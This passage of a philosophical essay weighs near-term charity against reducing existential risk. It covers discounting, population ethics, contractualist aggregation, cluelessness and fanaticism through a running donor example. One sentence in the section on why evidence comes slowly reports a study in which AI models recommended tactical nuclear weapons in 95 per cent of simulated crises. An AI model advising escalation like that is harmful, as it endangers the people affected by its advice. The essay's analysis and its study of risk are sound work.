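|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2v | 2v | 20v |
| 2 centuries | 0.16v | 1.6v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 0.09v | 0.8v | 8v |
| 10 centuries | 0.04v | 0.3v | 2.7v |
| 50 centuries | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v |

A high estimate of present risk supports catastrophe priority only when it comes with a forecast that the risk will soon fall to a very low level. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, whatever anyone does about the risk in the first century. When the dangerous period is a single century, doubling the present risk doubles the value of cutting it by a given proportion, as one would expect under catastrophe priority.

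This forecast can also determine whether A or B is better. Suppose v is worth 8 billion lives, so that losing this century counts as much as it did in the running example. If the risk stays at 20 per cent, preventing extinction protects 40 billion lives and the break-even reduction falls from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 40 million. If the risk drops to 0.1 per cent after this century, preventing extinction protects 8 trillion lives and the break-even reduction is 1 in 8 billion. Ana and Ben could agree on the present risk and on how much $3 million would reduce it, and still choose differently because they disagree about the risk in later centuries.

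Thorstad doubts the hypothesis. Pessimists think the risk is high because of new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety anyway, the first being that humanity will become wiser. This could include greater unity between nations, but China and India each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people. A single world government would therefore have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country has now, and pessimists need a much larger change.

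The second reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move labour into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but each country has an incentive to leave safety spending to others.

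Settling other planets, the third reason, would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at about 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six, and a hostile superintelligent machine could probably reach Mars. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum essay, argues against Thorstad that a widely distributed species would be much harder to wipe out. Thorstad replies that any protection from being separated by light years of empty space would come many millennia too late.

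He does not assess a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by giving control of civilisation to one entity that could manage every other risk. This is a large omission, because many pessimists expect AI to cause much of the present danger.

A second essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, objects to starting from a constant risk. It distinguishes state risks, which last as long as people live with something such as nuclear weapons, from transition risks, which may end once people have got through a change such as the invention of superintelligent AI. A model that repeats a transition risk every century exaggerates it.

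Uncertainty about the rate also matters. Stern's extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Suppose a rate ten times lower is equally credible. Averaging the two survival probabilities then gives about an 18 per cent chance of surviving that long, whereas averaging the rates first would give 0.4 per cent. Over long periods, the average chance of survival depends almost entirely on the lower rate.

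The essay then suggests that a credence of 5 or 10 per cent in lasting safety would be reasonable and might be enough. In the example above, with a 5 per cent credence that the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century and 95 per cent that it never falls, a 1 per cent cut is worth 0.11v, or 11 times Thorstad's figure for constant risk. In a forum discussion, Thorstad answers that even a small credence needs a positive argument, and that the risk might fall for a while and then rise again. He is right to ask for an argument, and 5 per cent is a guess. But a credence of just 1 in 200 would double the constant-risk figure, so anyone who relies on that figure also needs to be very confident that lasting safety will not come.

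### Influence that fades with time

Tarsney builds this sort of uncertainty into a comparison between $1 million for public health and $1 million for reducing existential risk. His model concerns the future from a thousand years ahead. Suppose the money has made the difference between a surviving civilisation and an empty planet. The difference lasts only until some later event cancels it. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved, or another intelligent species might have evolved to replace it if it had been lost. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that none has happened after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. The expected value of the money is

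d × ∫ V(t) e<sup>−λt</sup> dt,

where d is again the cut in the chance of catastrophe and V(t) is the value of having a civilisation in year t. The exponential term reduces the weight of distant years because nobody can predict that the difference will last that long.

If humanity stays on Earth at its present level of well-being, V is about 6 billion years of healthy life per year. With Tarsney's low figure for d, 2 in 100 trillion, spending $1 million on existential risk has an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the difference it makes lasts. He estimates that the same sum spent on public health yields 10,000 healthy years. To do better, the spending on existential risk has to make a difference that lasts more than about 83 million years on average, which means a λ below 1.2 in 100 million per year.

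If people settle other star systems, V grows roughly with the cube of time, and the spending on existential risk does better at any λ below 1.35 in 10,000 per year. This threshold is still demanding, since a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction each century implies a rate more than 16 times higher. But Tarsney chose several inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. If d were 1 in 10 billion and a civilisation confined to the solar system produced a hundred times as much value as today's, the spending would do better at any λ up to 0.6 per cent a year, which is above the rate implied by a 20 per cent risk each century.

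These results use a single guess for each input. When Tarsney allows for uncertainty, the longtermist option does much better. He argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand. He says the same of the chance that, if settlement happens, λ is one in a million or less. The probability that both conditions hold is then at least one in a million. If they do hold, the spending on existential risk is worth about 47 million times as much as the spending on health, so on average it is worth at least 47 times as much.

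Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious problem for longtermism but does not defeat it for someone who maximises expected value. On some reasonable views of the facts, though, almost all of longtermism's advantage comes from tiny probabilities of enormous gains. Whether a decision rule should give those probabilities so much influence is not a factual question.

Any estimate of a future century's value is a forecast. Kruus (2025) argues in the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* that if nobody has any idea whether the distant future will contain more well-being than suffering, reducing existential risk would be less cost-effective than some global health charities. Human well-being may have improved over recent centuries, but that is weak evidence about a period millions of years long.

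### Why the evidence comes slowly

Survival so far is weak evidence of how high the risk is. Suppose Ana puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent a century and Ben puts it at 20 per cent. The probability of surviving a decade is 99.9 per cent on Ana's estimate and 97.8 per cent on Ben's. An observer who started with equal confidence in both estimates would be only 55 per cent confident in Ana's after a century of survival. The effect of a grant is even harder to observe, because nobody can run history with and without the money, and a reduction in risk of 1 in a million would be too small to detect in any record of outcomes.

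Forecasters have no relevant track record either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance within about five years, although Tarsney notes that it remained above chance. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts made more than a century in advance that can now be scored. Kruus points out that even the International Monetary Fund's main economic forecast covers only two years.

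Researchers can study parts of the problem instead. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions an analysis in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Such a result may change how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. But it does not show how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would follow an AI model's advice, so two experts can accept the result and still draw different conclusions about the risk.

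They may also disagree about the reference class, the group of past cases from which to take a frequency or a precedent. Lohn describes one group of forecasters who were impressed by more intelligent species having driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and another who noted that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Both precedents are real, and more data about either would not show which one a new technology resembles.

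### Cluelessness

Option A's later effects are uncertain too, even though the 1,000 deaths it prevents are certain. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences, and that this leaves people who judge actions by their consequences without a guide. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that not knowing an act's long-run effects is harmless in simple cases. A passenger who holds up a bus for a few seconds may change which children are conceived that evening, and so who is alive centuries later. But the passenger has no reason to think these effects are more likely to be good than bad, or the reverse, and so can treat them as cancelling out in expectation.

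Complex cases are harder because there are reasons on both sides. Preventing child deaths from malaria may alter population growth, which could help or harm prosperity, the environment and political stability. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) describes the worry that such indirect effects are unlikely to cancel out and probably matter more than the effects people can assess. Treating the indirect effects as zero would ignore evidence that people have but do not know how to weigh.

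The problem therefore applies to both options. Somebody could avoid it by caring only about A's direct effects, but ignoring the other effects would be a moral choice. Greaves adds that cluelessness is just as serious a problem for other plausible moral theories, since they also give consequences some weight.

### When a credence is a range

Greaves suggests that people should have imprecise credences in complex cases. They would hold a set of probability functions, each of which fits the evidence, rather than give a claim a single probability. The forum essay *Should you go with your best guess?* defends this as a rational way to represent some kinds of uncertainty.

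Suppose the evidence about option B allows any d from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. B then prevents between 8 and 8,000 expected deaths, while A prevents 1,000. The range for d includes the break-even reduction of 1 in 8 million, so the evidence doesn't determine which option has the higher expected value.

Taking the middle of the range does not solve this, because the middle can be calculated in more than one way and the evidence about d does not show which to use. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is about 1 in 2 million, which gives B a score of roughly 4,000 and makes it the better option. The geometric mean, halfway between the ends on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 32 million, which gives B a score of 253 and makes A the better option.

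One rule for such cases, maximality, permits any option that no alternative beats on every probability function in the set, so the donor may choose either A or B. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2020) applies the rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity has far greater direct benefits. But if its indirect effects are important enough and uncertain enough, some permitted probabilities favour Make-A-Wish, and maximality no longer requires the donor to prefer preventing malaria. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the rule or to insist on precise credences. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* argues for precise credences and recommends estimating how the relevant variables move together, then choosing the action with the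 highest expected value. Someone who doubts that the evidence supports one set of estimates will also doubt the resulting choice.

Evidence can settle the choice by putting the whole range for d on one side of the break-even reduction, even if d remains uncertain. If a study ruled out everything above 1 in 10 million, A would be better at every remaining probability. Agreement about other facts can also settle the choice, by moving the break-even reduction. If Ana and Ben accepted that the risk of extinction would drop to 0.1 per cent after this century, the break-even reduction would be 1 in 8 billion, below the entire original range, and B would be better.

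### Separating ignorance from evidence against

Lohn argues that a single probability of catastrophe does not distinguish between having evidence against catastrophe and knowing very little about it. In his example, someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, so at least one face in six has a star and at most four in six do. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the upper figure Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance, which in this example comes from the three unseen faces.

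For AI risk, he proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. The corresponding probability, C/(C + N), leaves out ignorance.

An expert who says 25 per cent might therefore mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and so claim to know the odds completely. The expert might also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, and so have almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Two groups of forecasters who give probabilities of 0.1 and 25 per cent, a 250-fold difference, could even have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they do not know. Lohn does not claim this is true of any actual group, since nobody asked the forecasters the necessary questions.

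He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability and to add two more questions: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers also affect how to combine experts' opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the remaining 85 or 80 per cent, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 per cent. If each regards the remainder as evidence of safety, the combined Belief is 4.2 per cent under one standard rule and 3 per cent under another.

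Lohn concedes that different rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that these numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. He recommends them mainly because they communicate uncertainty better. They also have a practical limit for a donor choosing between A and B, because his questions are about whether a catastrophe will happen. The donor would also have to ask how strong the evidence is that the grant would lower the risk, and how strong the evidence is that it would make no difference.

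## Who counts and how losses add up

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben agree on the facts but disagree about morality. Both accept that option A would prevent 1,000 deaths, and that option B would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in a million, preventing 8,000 expected deaths. Ben counts every death equally, adds them up and chooses B. Ana can still choose A, because she may think that later deaths matter less, or that many small chances of death don't add up to something worse than 1,000 certain deaths.

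### Whether later deaths count for less

Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference, the δ of the Ramsey rule, and think a harm matters no less because it happens later. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that, from an impartial point of view, the date of a person's happiness makes no difference to its value. Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that the usual reasons for discounting concern things that tend to come with time, such as uncertainty or greater wealth, and that people should count those directly.

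Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the minority view with the case of a woman trapped in a military bunker who can stop only one of two missiles aimed at different towns. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the first, and anyone who discounts deaths by more than 0.26 per cent a year should agree. Lloyd doubts that weak imagination explains their answer, because we can stipulate that the two towns are equally easy to picture. He compares closeness in time to family or nationality, which many philosophers think can strengthen a duty. The comparison is open to doubt, since the residents of both towns are strangers to the woman.

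Survey evidence is mixed on whether people value future lives less than present ones. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd reviews, 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years would be as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. Frederick suspected that this question led people to think they ought to discount, and that some doubted the distant benefits would arrive.

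Another defence is based on kinship. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, argues that people alive today have stronger duties to their nearer descendants than to remote ones. Parfit had objected that such reasons do not justify discounting grave harms, which is a serious problem for anyone applying them to deaths.

Discounting also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that a rule that discounts future well-being favours older people over younger ones. At 3 per cent a year, the lifetime well-being of someone born 25 years after you counts less than half as much as yours.

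In the running example, pure time preference makes little difference if the catastrophe is near. At 1 per cent a year, a death in 50 years counts 0.61 times as much as a death now. If the catastrophe would happen then, B's score falls from 8,000 to about 4,900, and the break-even reduction moves from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 4.9 million. Ana would prefer A only at a rate above 4.2 per cent, whereas the median economist in the discounting survey recommended 0.5 per cent.

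The effect on remote generations is far larger. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today outweighs 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. If 80 million people were born every year for ever, and each life were discounted according to its date of birth, all of them together would count for only 8 billion present lives. Lloyd avoids this result by arguing that the weight of later people has to level off above zero. If it never fell below a tenth of the weight of a present life, a trillion future lives would count for at least 100 billion.

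### Whether people who may never exist count

So far, B's score has included only the people the catastrophe would kill. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it, so the loss of those generations is part of why extinction is bad. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot be worse off, so their absence does not count against extinction.

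Parfit raised an objection to each view. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, have a total of 1 trillion units. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, each worth one unit, have a total of 2 trillion. The total view therefore ranks the second population higher. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

His objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Suppose a country chooses a dirty energy policy that will damage people's health in 150 years. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so the people who suffer from the pollution would never have been born under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think their poor health is a reason against the policy.

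Solving the non-identity problem would not settle what is wrong with extinction. Under either energy policy, somebody will be alive in 150 years. A person can believe that whoever is alive then should have a good life, and still deny that people today have a reason to make sure anybody exists at all.

The dispute matters only for certain values of d. If the donor adds a trillion future lives to the 8 billion, the break-even reduction falls to about 1 in a billion. It falls to 1 in 10 trillion if the donor uses 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which Greaves and Tarsney call a typical lower-end estimate. The following table applies these thresholds to the earlier estimates of what $3 million, the cost of option A, would achieve.

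| Basis of the estimate | Cut in risk for $3 million | Present people only | Adding 1 trillion lives | Adding 10<sup>16</sup> lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's low figure | 1 in 17 trillion | A | A | A |
| Biosecurity, lowest estimate of the risk | 1 in 5 trillion | A | A | B |
| Biosecurity, highest estimate of the risk | 1 in 420 million | A | B | B |
| Extinction risk in general | 1 in 3.3 million | B | B | B |

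In the first and last rows, disagreement between Ana and Ben about population ethics would not affect the grant. They would both choose B at their agreed figure of 1 in a million, so giving priority to preventing catastrophe does not depend on the total view. Possible future lives can also be given partial weight. If each counted for a hundredth of a present life, a trillion of them would move the break-even reduction only to 1 in 18 million.

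A strict person-affecting view can also raise the threshold. If the catastrophe is 50 years away and half its victims are not yet born, someone who counts only people alive today will require a reduction of at least 1 in 4 million.

### Whether small chances of death add up

Ben adds up a 1-in-a-million chance of death for each of 8 billion people and treats the total as equivalent to 8,000 deaths. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), does not allow such sums. On this theory, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The philosopher Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes two restrictions on what counts as a reasonable objection. People may object only to what a principle does to them, not to its effect on total well-being. They must also object individually, so a hundred people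 facing a headache cannot pool their complaints against one person facing death.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, shows the appeal of rejecting aggregation with the example of a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make all the passengers late. If delays add up, some number of passengers is large enough to justify letting the man die. Most people think the bystander has to stop the train however many passengers it carries. Critics of aggregation explain that the man would lose his life, while each passenger would lose only a little time and nobody would experience the combined delay.

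But a complete ban on aggregation would also forbid sparing a million people a broken leg if the alternative was to spare one person two broken legs. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives this as a reason to look for a middle position. The most popular one is Alex Voorhoeve's limited aggregation, which has two steps:

1. Compare each person's claim with the strongest claim on the other side, and set it aside as irrelevant if it is much weaker.
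2. Add up the claims that remain, weighted by their strength, and satisfy the larger total.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by considering what people are permitted to refuse to sacrifice to save a stranger's life. They may refuse to become paralysed, so paralysis is relevant to death, and saving ten people from it can outweigh saving one life. But they must accept a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

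Curran applies these views to Arthur, a philanthropist. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI security research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives on average, but it lowers each citizen's risk of death by only 1 in 2 million. Curran thinks this makes each citizen's claim to Arthur's help too weak to be relevant. In her example, Harry can save a choking child only by crossing a road, where there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. It would be wrong for Harry to refuse, so by Voorhoeve's test a tiny risk of death is irrelevant when weighed against a nearly certain death.

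This step can be disputed. If 100 million people each had to accept an independent 1 in 2 million risk of death to save Arthur's ten patients, about 50 of them would die. Harry's duty to take such a risk alone does not imply that they should all take it together.

If Curran is right, the break-even reduction in the running example is much larger. Suppose the donor knows who the 1,000 people are. Each of them has a claim to a nearly certain benefit, while each person B protects has a claim to a 1 in a million chance of one. If a claim had to be at least a hundredth as strong as its strongest rival to be relevant, the break-even reduction would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 8 million. Just below that threshold, the donor would pass up nearly 80 million expected lives to save 1,000. If aggregation were banned entirely, B would have to be almost certain to work before the donor could choose it.

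### All-or-nothing risks

These comparisons use ex ante claims, which depend on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post claims depend instead on who suffers in each possible outcome. Using ex post claims might seem to help Ben, because if 8,000 people will die without the grant, there are 8,000 strong claims in its favour, even though nobody yet knows who those people are.

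Curran argues that this defence fails for most catastrophes because the people at risk live or die together. Option B has a 1 in a million chance of saving all 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody, so there is no outcome in which it saves 8,000. The donor therefore has to compare 1,000 nearly certain deaths with 8 billion deaths, each discounted by 99.9999 per cent. If B instead prevented a disease that struck people independently, it would almost certainly save about 8,000 lives, and an ex post contractualist could choose it.

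Her argument could also rule out some ordinary public policy. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. An engineering project could remove the risk, but the same money would save a patient called Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, yet on either approach the contractualist has to save Donald. Curran admits this is hard to accept.

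She replies that governments can justify a whole programme of protection against natural disasters because, over time, it is very likely to save somebody. She doubts that they can justify a programme against existential risk in the same way, because each measure changes the odds so little that the programme would need an impractical number of them. Even a programme that removed the risk completely might fail her test. If the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, the programme would probably save nobody, because the catastrophe would probably not have happened anyway.

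Curran acknowledges weaknesses in the reply. The strict contractualist view would favour a single certain rescue over a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, even though such a programme seems worth having. A useless measure could also be approved if it were bundled with a programme that works. In the later paper, she suggests that there may be no consistent moral theory that requires the bystander to stop the train and also allows governments to guard against catastrophes.

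### Named victims and statistical victims

The ex ante case for A depends on knowing who the 1,000 people are. If they will instead be picked at random from all 8 billion people alive, option A lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 8 million, and option B lowers it by 1 in a million. Everyone's prospects are better under B, so the same argument now favours B. When the victims are unknown, an ex ante contractualist has the same break-even reduction as someone who maximises expected value.

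The next table shows how much depends on details that don't affect Ben's calculation. It again sets d at 1 in a million, and B has the higher expected value in every row.

| Who A's 1,000 beneficiaries are | How B's risk falls on people | Ex ante contractualist | Ex post contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known individuals | All together | A | A |
| Known individuals | Independently | A | B |
| Anyone in the world, at random | All together | B | A |
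| Anyone in the world, at random | Independently | B | B |

Present harms usually fall between the two extremes. If bednets for a million people prevent 1,000 deaths, nobody knows whose lives they will save, but each recipient has a claim based on a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved. That claim is a thousand times stronger than one under B. A forum essay, *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, uses such differences to argue that contractualists should support the Against Malaria Foundation over work on existential risk.

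Ex ante claims seem to give the right answer about vaccines. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious disease but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child. About 100 children will die from it, yet beforehand, vaccination is in every child's interests. Somebody who considers only the eventual deaths may have to forbid it. The philosopher Johann Frick uses such cases to defend the ex ante approach.

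Francis thinks the ex ante approach gives far too much priority to known individuals. In his example, a lottery will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers, and you can save either all 800 or one Californian called Ted. The approach implies that you should save Ted, because he will certainly die if you do not choose him, while each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Francis regards this as plainly false, since it means letting 800 people die to save one.

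Frick answers that individual claims are only one part of morality, and that a second part, the good of saving more people, can outweigh them. Francis objects that this leaves the original problem unsolved. If the second part simply added up benefits, it would sometimes require preventing many headaches rather than a death. If it added up deaths but not headaches, it would already be a theory of limited aggregation, and Frick would have little need for the individual claims.

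In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska argues on contractualist grounds that people owe justifications to actual individuals, so a claim known to belong to a real person should take priority over one that may turn out to belong to nobody. On this view, the patient in the next room has a stronger claim than the possible victim of a catastrophe that may never happen, even when the expected losses are equal.

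The ex post approach escapes the problem of Ted and the New Yorkers, but Francis argues that it has another fault. Suppose Bill holds one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets and will die if his number comes up. It would be permissible to let him take that risk to spare 99 million other people a broken finger each. If another 99 million people also hold one ticket each, somebody will almost certainly die, and the ex post approach requires stopping the lottery and letting the fingers break. But no ticket holder faces a greater risk than Bill did alone. The claims have become stronger only because there are more of them, which is the kind of pooling that critics of aggregation set out to avoid.

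Francis therefore proposes judging a claim's relevance by the harm the person would suffer if the risk came true, then weighting the claim by the probability of that harm. A one-in-a-million risk of death is relevant to a certain death because both concern death. In the running example, B's 8 billion claims then add up to 8,000 lives, and the break-even reduction returns to 1 in 8 million.

Curran considers a similar order of steps and thinks it would make people absurdly cautious. For example, a new flight path might save many passengers time but create a tiny risk that a falling plane kills the only inhabitant of a remote island. If the islander's possible death made the passengers' claims irrelevant, nobody could approve the route. Francis also allows people to take tiny risks with others' lives for lesser benefits, and he distinguishes several senses in which a claim can be strong to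 make room for this. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, instead counts both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have had to live with.

### Present harms as injustices

Even a perfect theory of how to add up losses might miss what concerns many people who put present harms first. If particular people and companies are responsible for those harms, as Gebru, Bender and their co-authors argue, the victims are entitled to have them stop the harm and repair the damage, as well as to receive help from anyone who can give it. A company whose hiring software has rejected applicants because of their race has an obligation to those applicants that it cannot meet by funding pandemic research instead, even if the research would do more good.

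The strength of this argument for option A depends on whose money it is. The company has to make amends before it considers B. A donor who played no part in the wrong has no such duty, but may still think it worse for people to die from injustice than from bad luck.

Catastrophes can also be unjust. A company that built a dangerous system would impose a risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it. The argument from wrongdoing therefore separates biased software more clearly from an asteroid than from an engineered pandemic. Unlike the victims of biased software, the victims of an extinction cannot be compensated, so any duty to them has to be a duty of prevention.

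Some defenders of A appeal instead to priority for the worse off, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. One version weights improvements in each person's expected well-being, and Francis notes that it may imply that we should help people who face certain death ahead of people who face a small risk. At a reduction of 1 in a million, Ana would choose A if she gave its beneficiaries more than eight times the weight of everyone else. A weight of ten would return her break-even reduction to 1 in 800,000.

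Ben can answer that a global catastrophe would kill the worst off too. Suppose that 800 million people are as badly off as A's beneficiaries, and that Ana gives each of their deaths a weight of ten as well. B then protects the equivalent of 15.2 billion people, and Ana's break-even reduction falls to about 1 in 1.5 million, so she would now choose B. Ben's answer works if the extra weight depends on how badly off people are in general, and it would be stronger for disasters that the poor are less able to survive. It is weaker if the weight depends on the certainty that A's beneficiaries will die without help. Curran allows that a large risk to future people might strengthen their claims in the same way, since it would make their prospects poor.

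In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer considers what happens when donors repeatedly make the same choice. One grant to B may harm nobody, but a long series of them could draw resources away from people in need, particularly in low-income countries. She compares this to a law that does not mention a minority but gradually moves resources to its neighbours. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and one could reasonably say the law has seriously harmed it.

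She also explains why longtermists cannot easily accommodate this concern. She cites figures from Greaves and MacAskill, who estimate that $100 saves 0.025 lives if spent on bednets but the equivalent of 200 million if spent on pandemic preparedness. She argues that an absolute duty not to neglect present people would undermine longtermism altogether, while a duty that yields to high enough stakes would always be overridden, because trillions of lives may depend on the choice. With numbers this large, multiplying the value of a present life by ten or a hundred would not change the result.

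The dilemma is less severe if longtermists need only a modest share of world output. Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether the share would exceed 50 per cent, and they acknowledge that some readers would take a demand for 80 per cent as refuting the reasoning behind it. Even a small share could hurt low-income countries if donors took it from the money they now give those countries.

Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, writing in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), ask who would make the sacrifices and who would decide on them. They suspect that investors in AI have an interest in drawing attention to distant dangers, because this may protect profitable products from regulation today. Their support for this suspicion is an imagined billionaire and a general remark about who funds research on existential risk, which are weak evidence about anyone's motives. Their question about who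 decides is still reasonable if the suspicion is wrong. People who would lose a clinic so that a foundation could fund option B can reasonably ask for a say, even if they agree with the foundation about the value of d.

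## Small chances of preventing enormous losses

Suppose Ana and Ben now agree about morality as well as the facts. Both estimate d at 1 in a million, count every death equally and add up losses. Ben compares expected values and chooses B, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation, while A saves 1,000. Ana chooses A because B has a 999,999 in a million chance of achieving nothing. They differ only in their decision rules, and Ana still has to state hers.

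### Fanaticism

Ana might first ask what Ben's rule requires in more extreme cases. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can save one person from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has only a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, and would still favour it if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

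The problem arises even when all values are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is so large that that probability of gaining it is better than the certain benefit.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that avoiding this claim has unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 chance of ten years, then a 0.999² chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each one looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>.

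Every theory of how to rank such gambles has at least one of three awkward properties:

- A reckless theory prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any certain benefit, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly less likely prize, however much larger that prize becomes.
- A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

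A theory that lacks both the second and third properties must have the first, because a series of small improvements leads from the certain year to the gamble that will almost certainly fail.

Ana can reject option B without being timid. If each step from A to B lowers the probability of success by 0.1 per cent, there are about 13,800 equal steps, and each adds only about 0.115 per cent to the number of lives saved. She can refuse a gain that small without refusing every possible gain. But the rule she uses to refuse it also applies when the stakes are far higher, and there it must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

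### The price of each way out

The simplest timid theory sets an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of relieving poverty on Earth would then depend on how well life had gone in remote galaxies, since a universe already close to the limit has little room for improvement.

They also describe a coin toss between a long happy life and a short period of misery. The first option offers 10<sup>10</sup> happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second offers 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10<sup>10</sup> years is close enough to the limit, the first option is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra years.

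Even with an upper limit on value, a long shot can be the better choice. Suppose the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past. Helping everyone alive would add almost nothing to a world so close to the limit. An act that would help a few people only if the records were forged and the past was terrible could therefore be better, even though forgery is unlikely.

Recklessness has other difficulties. A reckless person who thinks an infinite benefit is better than any finite one must prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible and have to divide their resources between building a utopia and researching ways to achieve infinite value. If these descendants are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research as long as they aren't certain that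 infinite value is impossible. Recklessness also allows a gamble to be better than each of its possible results, so whatever the result, the player would want to exchange it for a new ticket.

Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. He argues that people who reject it must let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt, and that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This is good evidence that people neglect risks they ought to consider, but weaker evidence that someone who understands exactly what 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> means is wrong to refuse the gamble.

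### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Ana could refuse by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). If her threshold were 1 in 100,000, she could disregard B's 1 in a million chance and choose A.

One of Monton's arguments is that people live only once. Expected value is a good guide for someone who faces the same kind of choice many times, because the results average out, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-million gamble that often. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, which depends on the separate decisions of countless people. If they all maximise expected value, some of the long shots will eventually succeed. This reply works better for independent risks than for option B, because there is only one humanity to save and many grants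 address the same catastrophe.

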